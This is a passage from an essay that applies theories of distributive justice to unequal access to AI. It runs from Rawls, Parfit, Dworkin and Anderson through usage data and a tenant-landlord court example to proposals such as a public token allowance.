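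Behind the veil, our four people would have to pick a row without knowing which column is theirs. If they pick A, one of them will have 2 units, whereas under D everyone would have at least 14.

The economist John Harsanyi objected that someone with an equal chance of being any of the four should go by the average, which is 25 units in A and under 19 in D. Rawls replied that the people behind the veil have no basis for assuming equal chances and are choosing for their whole lives. He denied that his argument depends on extreme fear of risk. Real people seem to prefer a compromise. When the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups to choose principles for dividing income without knowing their own place, most chose the highest average with a guaranteed floor, and hardly any chose the difference principle. With a floor of 10 units, those groups would have picked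 C.

Rawls also had a less formal argument, about luck. Suppose the law lets anyone with the ability and the will apply for any job. The customer may still have 60 units because her parents sent her to a good school. If that seems unfair, we can add fair equality of opportunity, so that equally talented and willing people have the same prospects whatever their families. But she may then have 60 units because she was born quick with numbers, which she did nothing to earn either. Rawls thought anyone troubled by one kind of luck would, on reflection, be troubled by the other.

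The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, sympathised with this argument but pointed out that it proves little. If the customer owes her units to luck, she may have no principled objection to losing some, but it doesn't follow that everyone should have the same number or that the neighbour should have as many as possible. A utilitarian could agree that she owes her units to luck and still choose A.

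The difference principle also distinguishes inequalities that help the worst-off from inequalities that have grown too large to help. Everyone gains in the move from B to D, so the neighbour has reason to welcome the customer's larger share. In the move from D to C, the customer gains another 15 units and the neighbour loses 4. Rawls would call C unjust, because lowering the highest share would raise the lowest. Someone who ranks the distributions only by their smallest share would put B second, ahead of C and A.

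### Having enough

In 1987 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against egalitarians for a view called sufficiency. He held that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter that some had more.

He imagined ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when there are only forty units. If each got four units, all ten would die, while unequal shares could save eight. AI can have thresholds too. If keeping a small firm's accounts takes an AI assistant 13 hours a week, B gives each of the four people slightly too little time to finish the job.

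Nearly all egalitarians agree that people should have enough. They object to Frankfurt's further claim that nothing else about the distribution matters once everyone has enough. If 10 units are enough, he would see nothing wrong with C, where the customer has four times as much as the neighbour.

The other difficulty is where to set the threshold. *A Theory of Justice* raised this objection to such views in a passage that *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* quotes: "how is the social minimum to be selected and adjusted to changing circumstances?" In the table, the result depends on the threshold. At 10 units, B, C and D all pass, and C has the largest total. At 12, C fails, and D has the largest remaining total. At 15, every row fails. The threshold could also change quickly, since what a person needs in order to compete for a job depends partly on what the other applicants have.

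A threshold can also direct help to the wrong person. If the only aim is to get as many people as possible up to 10 units, a spare unit should go to someone who has 9, even if someone else has 2.

### Priority and levelling down

All four people have more in D than in B. Moving from B to D gives the neighbour 2 more units and the customer 13 more. A strict egalitarian who still chooses B is choosing rules that are worse for everybody.

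Few egalitarians are so strict. Most are what Parfit calls pluralists, who care about equality but also think it better if people are better off, so they can choose D. But a pluralist who thinks inequality is bad in itself must still say that B is better than D in one way. Parfit's levelling-down objection is that B isn't better in any way. Suppose a fire destroys enough servers to bring everyone in D down to 12 units. The four people are now equal, but the fire has helped none of them, and it is hard to see what is good about it.

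Larry Temkin argues in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* that egalitarians can resist the objection. He denies its premise that nothing can be bad in any way unless it is bad for somebody. Many people think it is bad if a torturer lives happily while his victims suffer, even if making him miserable would do the victims no good. If that is a sensible view about desert, egalitarians can hold a similar view about equality. Temkin's reply makes the egalitarian position consistent, but it probably won't persuade anyone who sees nothing good about the fire.

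An egalitarian can also avoid the objection by holding that equality matters only in how people treat one another. Parfit calls this view deontic egalitarianism, as opposed to telic egalitarianism, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. A deontic egalitarian doesn't have to welcome the fire, but can still insist that a government hand out equal quotas of AI, since unequal ones would be a kind of favouritism.

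The deontic view may give us no reason to object to inequality that nobody caused. Parfit imagines that we are about to hand out equal shares of something when a gust of wind scatters them unequally. If equality mattered only because favouritism is wrong, we would have no reason to gather the shares up and start again. Many deontic views also apply only to members of the same society. A person in a country with no data centres might then have no complaint about the four people in the table, however much AI they had.

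Parfit's alternative, the priority view, holds that benefiting someone matters more the worse off that person is, whether or not anyone else is better off. He found the idea in an example by Thomas Nagel, who imagined having one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. In Parfit's rough numbers for their well-being, the healthy child would be at 25 and the other at 9 if the family moved to the suburbs. If they moved to a city where the second child could get special treatment, the children would be at 20 and 10. The healthy child would gain much more from the suburbs than the other would from the city, but Nagel thought it more urgent to help the child who was worse off.

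Adding the square roots of people's shares is one way to make the priority view exact. Giving one more unit to a person with 2 adds about 0.32 to the sum, while giving it to a person with 60 adds about 0.06. C has the highest sum, at 18.1, compared with 17.6 for A. But the priority view doesn't require square roots. Someone who gives the worse-off even more weight could divide 1 by each share, add the results and choose the distribution with the smallest sum. She would choose D, at 0.224, over C, at 0.238.

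Parfit's own figures measure benefits, so each extra unit does equal good to whoever gets it. The table counts hours of AI, and the sixtieth hour usually does a person less good than the third hour. If the good rises only with the square root of the hours, an ordinary utilitarian will choose C without any special concern for the neighbour. Parfit (1991), in *On giving priority to the worse off*, based priority on the diminishing moral importance of benefits, not on the diminishing usefulness of resources.

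### Dworkin's auction

Ronald Dworkin wanted people to have equal resources overall, rather than equal amounts of any one thing such as AI. In 1981 he imagined shipwrecked people on an island that nobody owns. Each receives the same number of clamshells and uses them to bid for land, animals and other resources. The auction ends when nobody prefers another person's bundle to her own, a condition he called the envy test. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022), a set of course notes, points out that using a market to define equal shares is unusual, since people normally blame markets for inequality.

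Suppose the four people each have 100 clamshells, and an hour of AI costs one clamshell. The customer buys 60 hours. The neighbour buys 2 and spends the other 98 clamshells on a house with a large garden. Row A could be the result, and if nobody wanted to swap bundles, Dworkin would consider the four people equal. Row B could fail his test if the four had equal hours of AI but only the customer had a house. Like Nozick's followers, he could not choose a row from the table alone, because the table leaves out everything else people own.

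The auction cannot divide people's bodies and talents. Dworkin considered letting everyone bid for each other's labour as well, but rejected the idea because it would lead to what he called "the slavery of the talented". In his example, Adrian could earn a great deal by farming but would rather write poetry. Others would bid high for his labour, so he would have to spend most of his clamshells to keep his own time.

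He proposed insurance instead. As Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) explains, we ask how much insurance against a condition the average person would buy if nobody knew who had it. The state then collects the premiums as a tax and pays people who have the condition. Suppose one person in a hundred is born blind and needs $3,000 a year of extra AI to read documents aloud and describe streets. The insurance would cost each person about $30 a year. If the average person would pay that, blind people should get the service.

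Dworkin's hypothetical insurance method produces a specific amount, which a demand that everyone have enough does not. That amount depends on a guess about what people would have bought, and a blind woman who would have wanted more insurance than average still gets the average. Dworkin thought the method was as close as a society could get to giving people a real choice.

### Whether AI is a primary good

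Rawls compared people by their primary goods, which he first described as things a rational person wants whatever else he wants. His list includes rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth. *Artificial Persons* (2026) quotes his later definition of primary goods as "all-purpose means" for pursuing one's own idea of a good life, and stresses that distributing them doesn't require comparing people's happiness.

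*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) discusses adding AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to the list. A person can use agents to run a business, organise a protest or plan a pilgrimage, so they look like all-purpose means. The paper calls the resulting policy "universal basic agency" and describes it as a promising idea for further research. Under this policy, everyone could use agents good enough to be really useful, even if others had better ones or more of them.

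They also distinguish between whether people can get agents at all, how good the agents are, and how many each person can run. The table shows only quantity. If the neighbour's 14 hours in D came from a much weaker model than the customer's 25, the gap between them would be wider than it looks.

One reason to doubt that AI belongs on Rawls's list of primary goods is that a telephone and a bank account also help with almost any plan, and he listed neither. He kept to broad categories, and income covers most things people can buy. AI needs its own place on the list only if a person with a fair income, equal liberties and good opportunities could still lack it in a way that mattered. This could happen if no company would serve the person's region, but the complaint would then be about a lost opportunity, which is already on the list. A narrower proposal is to add AI literacy, on the grounds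 that citizens who don't understand what these systems can do may be unable to judge policies about them. AI literacy is a better candidate in one respect, because money alone does not provide it.

In Rawls's theory, AI is probably best seen as a means to primary goods rather than a primary good itself, and it becomes more important as jobs and public services come to depend on it. Dworkin's approach would treat it as one resource among many. Under either approach, a person can still need AI badly.

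Even if AI is a primary good, it does not follow that the difference principle requires D, because Rawls applied the principle to what he called the basic structure, not to each good separately. The basic structure includes the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy, and Rawls judged it by an index that combines the primary goods.

Suppose one set of rules gives the neighbour 14 hours of AI and an income of $20,000, and another gives him 10 hours and $26,000. Rawls would ask which combination someone in the worst-off group would rationally prefer. If it is the second, the difference principle favours the rules that give the neighbour less AI and more income.

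The person with the least AI also may not be in the worst-off group. Rawls suggested defining that group as everyone with about an unskilled worker's income and wealth or less, or as everyone below half the median. If the first column in the table represented a rich retired surgeon who disliked computers, his 2 hours in A would be no reason to change the rules.

*Towards Just AI Systems* argues that applying the principle to one AI system at a time can even backfire. Suppose the designers of a legal service can give Ann 3 units of benefit and Ben 9, or give each of them 4, and the designers of a medical service can give Ann 9 and Ben 3, or give each of them 4. If both teams maximize the smallest benefit, Ann and Ben will each end up with 8 units in total. If both teams had chosen the unequal option, each person would have had 12.

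Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind who later co-wrote the paper on agents, argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI is now part of society's basic structure. He points to models that influence who gets bail, welfare payments and loans. These decisions deeply affect people's lives, and over time they can widen or narrow the inequalities that just institutions should limit. So the difference principle applies, and an AI system in such a role should leave the worst-off at least as well off as any other possible design would. Citizens should also be able to learn and accept the reasons for using it, which counts against secret credit scores.

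Gabriel adds that letting companies build what they like and redistributing the profits later is not enough. If a welfare office's model wrongly marks the neighbour as a likely fraud, a cheque at the end of the year will not restore his self-respect. This is persuasive, but if regulators apply his test to each system separately, it has the weakness illustrated by the two services above. It works better as a requirement for a country's institutions as a whole.

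His essay is also mainly about AI that institutions use on people. The neighbour has an interest in a fair lending model even if he has no AI account. Sharp and colleagues' paper on agents deals with AI that people use for themselves. They appeal to Rawls, but they want everyone to have agents of sufficient quality, which is nearer to Frankfurt's view. A follower of the difference principle would also ask whether the customer's better agents benefit the neighbour.

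### Equal hours and unequal benefit

A principle of distribution has to specify what people should have and how to divide it. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, calls these the measure and the rule. In a 1979 lecture, Amartya Sen objected to Rawls's measure because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. He proposed comparing people's capabilities instead, meaning what each person is actually able to do and be.

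In row B, the government could measure the equal shares in tokens, so that 12 hours would mean the number of tokens an English speaker uses in that time.

- The customer writes in English and gets the full 12 hours of benefit.
- The neighbour is blind and uses half his tokens to have letters and web pages described to him, which leaves him 6 hours for everything else.
- The nurse works in a language that takes three times as many tokens as English to write the same thing, so she gets the equivalent of 4 hours.
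- The shopkeeper cannot tell a correct answer from a confident mistake, so he may get nothing, or even lose money.

For the customer, the neighbour and the nurse to get 6 hours of benefit each, the government would have to give them 6, 12 and 18 hours' worth of tokens respectively. That would leave 12 hours' worth for the shopkeeper, but no number of tokens would solve his problem, because he needs lessons.

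Rawls had a partial answer. He assumed at the start that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within the normal range, and he worried that harder cases could "distract our moral perception" by arousing pity. He also thought a society needs a measure that everyone can check, and it is much easier to check what people earn than how well their lives are going.

This answer is weak about blindness and language. Officials can verify both as easily as income, and neither is unusual when a government plans to give AI to everybody. Rawls has a better point about skill and motivation. If the shopkeeper gets little out of AI because he finds it boring, few people would want officials to investigate and send him extra.

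Ahn (2026) takes up Sen's objection in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, arguing that AI used in education or welfare must do more than offer everyone the same interface. Disability, language, poverty and the burden of caring for relatives all affect what people can do with it. Ahn recommends accessible designs, explanations in several languages and enough human staff to advise people, but notes that someone has to decide who gets this help first.

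In *AI and Social Justice*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Alessandra Buccella argues that a just society must give everyone access to AI, because it must give all its members certain basic capabilities and AI now helps determine whether they have them. Practical access requires at least a computer, fast internet and basic software, while intellectual access includes learning about AI's limits. Because capabilities are freedoms, she argues, people must also be able to refuse to use AI. Groups that suffer from biased systems should be able to appeal a decision or keep AI out of it altogether.

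Most of her examples don't quite support the conclusion. She mentions AI that coordinates evacuations, manages hospital resources and helps engineers design safer houses, but the neighbour can benefit from all of these without using a computer. They show that he needs a hospital that uses AI well. To show that he needs his own account, she would need examples in which people must use AI themselves, such as a tax office that deals with the public only through a chatbot.

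### Equality of standing

Elizabeth Anderson thought egalitarians had become too interested in luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes luck egalitarianism as a set of attempts to make distribution suitably sensitive to luck and responsibility. In 1999 Anderson objected that a government following such theories would insult the people it helped and abandon the rest. She imagined the letters it might send with compensation cheques, telling recipients that they were unattractive or had no talents anyone wanted. Someone whose troubles were his own fault might get nothing, however desperate he became.

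A luck egalitarian might give a neighbour 10 extra hours of AI because he is bad with computers, and refuse them to a shopkeeper because he skipped the free classes. Anderson, a relational egalitarian, would object to both reasons. She thought that people have a lifelong claim to the capabilities they need to take part as equal citizens whom nobody can dominate, so the shopkeeper would keep that claim even though he skipped the classes.

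She would not choose a row from the table until she knew what the hours allowed people to do to one another. If every public office has a counter and a telephone, having only 2 hours in A may not harm the neighbour as a citizen, but if the courts and the job centre accept only long forms that nobody can complete without AI, it could shut him out of ordinary public life. In C, she would want to know whether the customer's 40 hours could let the customer control the neighbour.

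Some theorists doubt that standing can be distributed. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) describes their view that respect and esteem are part of how people deal with each other, and that it is a mistake to treat them as divisible goods. A government can give the nurse 12 hours of AI, but it cannot hand out respect in the same way, and more hours won't fix the problem if every speech model misunderstands her accent. The paper itself favours Nancy Fraser's theory, which treats distribution and recognition as two dimensions of justice. That seems right in the nurse's case, since fixing the accent problem would take both money and a willingness to treat speakers like her as normal users.

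Distributive egalitarians can reply that fairness requires more than equal standing. Two people might treat each other with full respect while one had six times as much of something useful merely because of where she was born. Anderson could find nothing wrong with this if it gave her no power over the other person, but many people would still think it unfair.

### Incentives

The most common practical objection to sharing AI is that it would leave less AI to share. Companies spend enormous sums on chips because they expect to profit, and they would spend less if a government took the profits.

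This is a strong objection to B, where equality means losing more than half the units. It is much weaker against the difference principle, which already allows for incentives. Rawls thought that entrepreneurs' better prospects might encourage them to do things that help workers in the long run. He did not try to establish how far this is true, and insisted only that anyone defending the inequality must argue something of the kind. The customer can keep her 25 hours in D because the neighbour would have less if she did not have them, but she cannot defend 40 hours in C this way, since the extra 15 leave him worse off.

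The comparison depends on the figures, which we have assumed. If equal shares reduced the total only from 100 to 96, B would give each person 24 hours, and even someone who cared only about the smallest share would choose B over D. How much investment a given tax would discourage is a question for economists, and we cannot answer it from a principle of justice.

The largest total may also harm people not counted in the table. Tsaoussidis (2025), in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, argues that wider access to AI is essential for equal opportunity but that unlimited growth in its use could consume energy and other resources unsustainably. If the 100 units in A used up resources that later generations will need, even a utilitarian might prefer D.

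Cohen objected to the incentive argument. The customer tells the neighbour that if he votes to cut her share to 12 hours, she will work less and he will suffer. This may be true, but only because she would choose to work less. Cohen compared such an argument to a kidnapper's: children should be with their parents, the parents will get their child back only if they pay, so they should pay. The parents may well have good reason to pay, but the kidnapper cannot use this argument to justify himself. If the customer really believed that inequalities should help the worst-off, she would do the same work for a smaller share.

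The comparison is unfair to someone whose extra reward only makes up for long or unpleasant hours. As Parfit notes, such a reward need not create any real inequality. Rawls's defenders also reply that his principles apply to institutions and leave people free to choose their own work. Cohen's point about the customer's character still holds. But a government cannot make people generous by law, and as long as it has to choose among these four rows, the neighbour is better off in D than in B.

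### Treating products as if nobody had made them

Nozick complained that egalitarians treat goods like manna from heaven. The table may seem open to this complaint because it lists hours of AI without mentioning the engineers or the power stations.

Rawls agreed with more of this than people often realise. He used the term "allocative justice" for dividing a given collection of goods among people who did not produce them, and said it was not his subject. He wrote that "there is simply no answer" to the abstract question of which division of an existing stock is best. He would compare the rows only as the expected results of four sets of rules.

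Parfit answered the complaint differently, beginning with real manna. In his first case, the wind blows more of it into some people's laps than others', and it is hard to believe that the lucky ones have a right to keep the extra. In the second, everyone works equally hard and with equal skill, but some have richer soil. In the third, the soil is the same, but some were born with more talent. In the last, the talents are the same, but some people work harder because they enjoy it. Luck plays a part in every case, and Parfit asked whether adding work is enough to cancel it. He allowed that a reasonable person might stop somewhere along the series, and many egalitarians stop at effort.

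AI companies fall at several points in this series. One may do better than an equally skilled rival because it built its data centre near a cheap source of electricity, and another because it hired an unusually gifted engineer. These examples weaken the view that whoever makes something must be allowed to keep all of it, but the maker may still have a better claim to it than anyone else. Parfit mostly avoided that question by assuming cases in which nobody has a special claim to the goods.

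Egalitarians can therefore deny that they ignore production, but they still disagree with libertarians. In Rawls's theory, the customer's work entitles her to whatever the rules offer, and the rules should offer her more only if this helps the worst-off. Nozick thought that even before anybody writes any rules, she could have a claim to what she makes. If she had built all the servers herself and the other three had contributed nothing, many people who at first favored B would probably want to give her more than 12 hours.

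## How unequal AI use is, and when inequality harms those with less

The hours in the table of four people were illustrative, but real AI use is unequal too. Researchers have mostly measured this inequality by counting who uses AI at all. They have published much less about how much each person uses, and hardly anything that compares the quality of what rich and poor people get.

### Between countries

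More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), while a quarter of the world's population is offline. The capacity to build AI is far more concentrated. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. But people can use AI that their country did not build, so a country's share of computing power is a poor measure of its people's access.

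Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. Microsoft takes anonymised records of activity on its own software and adjusts them for each country's devices, internet access and population. The report compares the Global North, roughly the rich countries, with the Global South.

| Period | North | South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
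|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The last row comes from a later update by the company, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *微软报告* (2026).

Microsoft describes the divide as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly moved. When use of a technology starts near zero and rich countries get it first, the gap in points will grow for some years, even if poor countries later catch up.

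Countries also vary widely around these averages. Two in three people use AI tools in some rich economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the UN Development Programme. In the United States the rate is 33.0%, about half of Singapore's, so national wealth is not the only cause.

Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026) measures use of one product, the company's model Claude. The company sampled a million conversations from a week in February 2026 and adjusted for each country's working-age population. The 20 countries with the heaviest use per person accounted for 48% of the adjusted total, up from 45%. Within the United States, by contrast, the top five states' share fell from 30% to 24% in six months.

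### Connection, language, money and interest

Lack of internet use explains a good part of the gap in AI use between North and South. By Microsoft's figures, 90.1% of people in the North use the internet, compared with 65.7% in the South. Dividing AI users by internet users shows that about 31% of internet users in the North use AI, compared with 23% in the South. If the South had the same share of people online as the North, and its internet users still used AI at the current rate, about 21% of its people would use AI, and the gap would shrink from 12.1 points to 6.4. This probably overstates the effect of getting more people online, because those still offline tend to be poorer and less educated than those already online.

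Language explains some of the rest. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. In Japan, which is rich and well connected, the share of people who use AI grew by 34% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. During that period, OpenAI released a model that scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a hard general test. Microsoft thinks the better Japanese contributed to the growth, though new government policies took effect at the same time.

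In June 2025, the US Census Bureau asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. In households with incomes below $25,000 a year, 40.2% said yes, compared with 76.7% in those with $150,000 or more, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026).

Lack of money cannot explain all of this, because the best-known chatbots have free versions. Employed people were also much more likely to report using AI than unemployed people (66.7% against 44.1%), and only 29.6% of people who had not finished high school reported using it. Part of the gap may reflect how useful AI is in different jobs, since an office worker has more documents to summarise than a cleaner, as well as a higher income.

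Most people who could afford an AI subscription don't buy one. In *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, Illingworth (2026) cites PNC Bank card data showing that about 2% of US households paid for AI, nearly all of them $20 a month, while roughly a quarter paid for video streaming. The data don't include subscriptions that employers buy. Still, many of the streaming customers could presumably afford another $20 a month if they wanted AI enough. Illingworth also cites a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults, half of whom had never used a chatbot.

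Some people who don't use AI may have chosen not to. McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that young adults are the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves. Someone who avoids AI for this reason has no complaint about access.

Children's case is different because their parents' habits influence them. In *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, Diliberti (2026) surveyed about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers and found that richer parents use AI more and encourage their children to use it too, which a free account would not do.

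All these figures go out of date quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The Census survey was therefore taken when far fewer people used AI regularly.

### Free and paid accounts

In a count of AI users, someone who sends a few free messages counts the same as someone who runs AI all day. In *Access to AI compute is a social justice issue*, the British writer James O'Malley (2026) writes that he pays $20 a month for ChatGPT and still reaches his usage limit, after which he has to wait hours or even days to use it again. He could get five times as much usage for $100 a month, but he would have to give up other things he pays for.

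Paying for Claude also widens the choice of models to include every class, and in Anthropic's February sample paying users chose the most capable class for 51% of their use. According to Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, work conversations about tasks of the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those about tasks of the worst-paid third. This compares tasks rather than people, since a cleaner might ask for help with a marketing plan.

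Practice also seems to matter. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or about 4 points higher after Anthropic adjusted for task, model, language and country. Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded. People who found it useless had also stopped using it, which raises the experienced group's success rate. If the effect is real, someone who gets access late will succeed less often than earlier users for a while, even with the same kind of account.

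None of these studies compared people with free and paid accounts on the same task. That comparison would best measure what the neighbour loses by not paying.

### Goods whose value depends on what others have

Even a large gap may not harm the person with less. To tell when it does, we need the idea of a positional good, which Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift analysed in *Equality, Priority, and Positional Goods* (2006). In *More on Positional Goods*, a 2004 blog post describing a draft, Brighouse defined a good as positional if its absolute value to the people who have it depends on their place in the distribution.

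A university degree is partly positional. If employers interview the best-qualified applicants, a graduate's chance of an interview falls when other applicants get doctorates, even though she knows as much as before. What she learned about history or chemistry is not positional, since she can enjoy it no matter how much others know.

The levelling-down objection to equality is that nothing is good about making one person poorer if nobody becomes richer. This objection is weaker for positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much others have. For example, a graduate competing with someone who has a doctorate would be better off if the rival lost it. Freiman's *Priority and Position* (2014) explains that someone who gives priority to the worse-off can therefore favour reducing the advantages of the better-off without thinking that equality matters in itself. Devon Cass describes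 a similar argument about sufficiency, in which the amount that counts as enough can rise with what competitors have.

Positional goods are different from rival goods. A place on a server is rival, because if the customer takes the last one, the neighbour cannot use the model at all. The neighbour's answer from the model is positional if it loses value when the customer gets a better one, even though he still has his.

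### A tenant and a landlord in court

Suppose a landlord wants to evict a tenant, and each uses AI to help prepare a case. We can give each side's presentation a strength and let the tenant's chance of winning be the strength of her presentation divided by the sum of both strengths.

| | Tenant | Landlord | Tenant's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Both use AI, and his is much better | 3 | 9 | 25% |
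| Both use AI of the same quality | 3 | 4.5 | 40% |
| Only the tenant uses AI | 3 | 3 | 50% |

In the second row, the tenant has better tools than before and her case is 50% stronger, but her chance of winning has fallen from 40% to 25%. Taking away the landlord's AI would double her chance to 50% without giving her anything. Giving both of them the same AI would return her chance to 40%, and each would have spent money on it without improving their odds.

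In real courts, some arguments win however well the other side writes, such as that the landlord never gave the notice the law requires. Suppose that 20 in every 100 tenants have a decisive defence like this, that none of them would find it alone, and that AI always finds it. Those 20 now win. If the other 80 each have a 25% chance, another 20 win, which makes 40 in all, the same as before AI. If more than 20 have such a defence, tenants as a group gain from AI even though their landlords have much better tools, and if fewer do, they lose.

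If the landlord already had a lawyer and the tenant had nobody, a competent chatbot could add much more to the tenant's case than to the landlord's. The UN panel thinks AI may narrow skill gaps between people doing the same task while widening gaps between firms and between countries. But AI could make it cheaper for landlords to start cases, so that more tenants end up in court. To find out which effect is larger, somebody would have to compare the number of cases and their results before and after people started using AI.

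Translating a letter is a simpler case. If the neighbour gets a letter from his grandmother's village in a language he cannot read, a free model that translates it gives him the whole benefit. Even if the customer translates a thousand contracts with a better model, the neighbour's letter is no harder to understand.

A pupil can learn algebra with AI even if other pupils have better access to it, but their advantage can keep her out of a good school if places go only to the top tenth in an exam.

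More AI is not always better. The UN panel describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Compared with pupils without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems, and those with an AI tutor that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127% better. In a later test, the pupils who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. A poor pupil with no AI could end up knowing more than a rich one who let a chatbot do the homework, though both would have been better off with the guided tutor than with the chatbot.

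### Frazier's "tokenocracy" and O'Malley's social justice argument

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, worries about contests like the one between the tenant and the landlord. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026), he warns that the people who can spend most on AI could get better justice, more opportunity and a bigger say in government. He wants Congress to fund a monthly allowance of tokens that every American could spend on any certified model.

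His main character is Maria, an invented restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord's lawyer uses AI to draft an eviction notice, her insurer uses it to deny her claim, and a competitor uses it to cut costs and undercut her prices. She has a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges.

O'Malley argues that if AI turns out as useful as its makers hope, and compute stays scarce and expensive, how much thinking a person can apply to a problem will depend on what they can pay. He imagines AI agents that manage people's money, organise their calendars and negotiate with the government over their benefits. The rich would have more of this help than the poor, and he thinks the left should take up this issue.

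Only some of the two writers' examples are positional.

| Example | Does another person's better AI make this person worse off? |
|---|---|
| Fighting an eviction (Frazier) | Yes, if the landlord's case improves more |
| Running a restaurant (Frazier) | Yes, if a rival takes the customers |
| Having a doctor who uses AI (Frazier) | No, unless patients compete for the same appointment |
| Getting higher test scores (Frazier) | Only where someone ranks the pupils |
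| Owning a car that avoids crashes (Frazier) | No, and other people's safer cars are less likely to hit this person |
| Organising a calendar (O'Malley) | No |
| Claiming benefits (O'Malley) | Only if the money or the number of places is limited |

In the non-positional examples, the poor person may still have a serious complaint. If AI helps doctors find cancers early, a patient whose doctor lacks it may die of something treatable. Taking AI away from other patients would not help her. Her complaint is about what she lacks, and it would be just as strong if nobody else had AI and society could easily provide it.

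Frazier's evidence for the legal examples is more about lawyers than AI. He reports that having a representative lowers a person's chance of removal from the United States by 35 percentage points, and that landlords usually have lawyers while tenants don't. These facts suggest that unequal help can decide cases, and it is reasonable to compare a lawyer to a very good legal AI, but this inequality existed before chatbots. He also cites a Stanford study in which law professors preferred AI answers to other professors' answers 75% of the time. If a tenant could get advice that good for $20, AI might reduce the existing inequality more than it creates new inequality.

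His allowance would help, but it might not be enough. If it raised the tenant's strength in the second row of the court table from 3 to 5, her chance of winning would rise from 25% to about 36%. That is still below the 40% she had before anyone used AI, because the allowance does not limit the landlord.

O'Malley's evidence is mostly his own experience, and he admits that his problem is merely annoying. His larger claim is a prediction. It would be much stronger if offices and employers began to assume that everyone had an agent, as many now assume that everyone has a smartphone, because people without an agent would then lose something they have today.

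Studies of whole countries have not yet established harm from unequal use either. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) argues that the company's data do not really support a *Financial Times* headline that rich countries' greater use of AI "risks deepening inequality". The UN panel cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Denmark. If AI caused the American fall, it did real harm, but employers' use of AI could have caused that harm even if the workers had excellent AI themselves.

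The evidence shows wide gaps in AI use and gives good reason to expect that these gaps harm people with less access in contests such as lawsuits, though nobody has yet measured how large that harm is.

### Whether the loser of a competition has a complaint

A libertarian can accept all of this and still deny that anyone has wronged Maria. When a rival restaurant cuts its prices, her customers leave because they prefer the cheaper meal, and she never had a right to their business. Nozick asked whether a rejected suitor can legitimately complain that the woman chose a smarter, better-looking man who had done nothing to earn those advantages. The rival's advantage from AI seems no different, provided he acquired the AI honestly. Maria's customers, some of them poorer than she is, also get cheaper food.

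This reply works for the restaurant but not for the court. If the tenant's lease entitles her to stay, and she loses only because the landlord used AI to file 300 pages that obscured her argument, the judgment takes away something that was hers. Libertarians care about property and contracts, so they should want courts that decide cases correctly. Nozick himself thought that people may object to unreliable procedures, which is why his minimal state forbids private enforcement based on methods such as reading tea leaves. The same argument applies to Maria and her insurer if her policy covered the loss.

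The tenant's complaint is then against the court for using an unreliable procedure, and it does not obviously entitle her to AI. The court could instead give her a lawyer, or have the judge look for the defences that tenants usually miss. If she owes six months' rent and has no defence, a libertarian will say she has no complaint, however good the landlord's software was.

### Whether falling prices close the gap

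The other common reply is that the neighbour need only wait, because AI keeps getting cheaper. This has been true for a fixed level of ability. OpenAI charged developers $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 and $5 for GPT-4o, a stronger model, fourteen months later. ChatGPT's $20 subscription, which began in February 2023, was the same price in September 2026 but gave access to far better models.

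This is nearly a complete answer for translating letters. The neighbour has what he needs once a free model translates his grandmother's language well, even if the customer spends a thousand times as much.

The reply is weaker where people compete, because the landlord can buy at the lower price too. Suppose the tenant spends $20 on AI and the landlord spends $100, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the AI they buy in total. He gets five times as much as she does, so her chance is one in six. If the price falls to a tenth and they spend the same amounts, both get ten times as much AI and her chance is still one in six.

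Her chance improves only if extra AI eventually stops helping. If eight units are enough to research an ordinary rent dispute completely, both sides reach that amount after the price falls, and her chance rises to a half. Falling prices should therefore help people in simple disputes more than those in complicated ones, where there is always another document to search or another argument to test.

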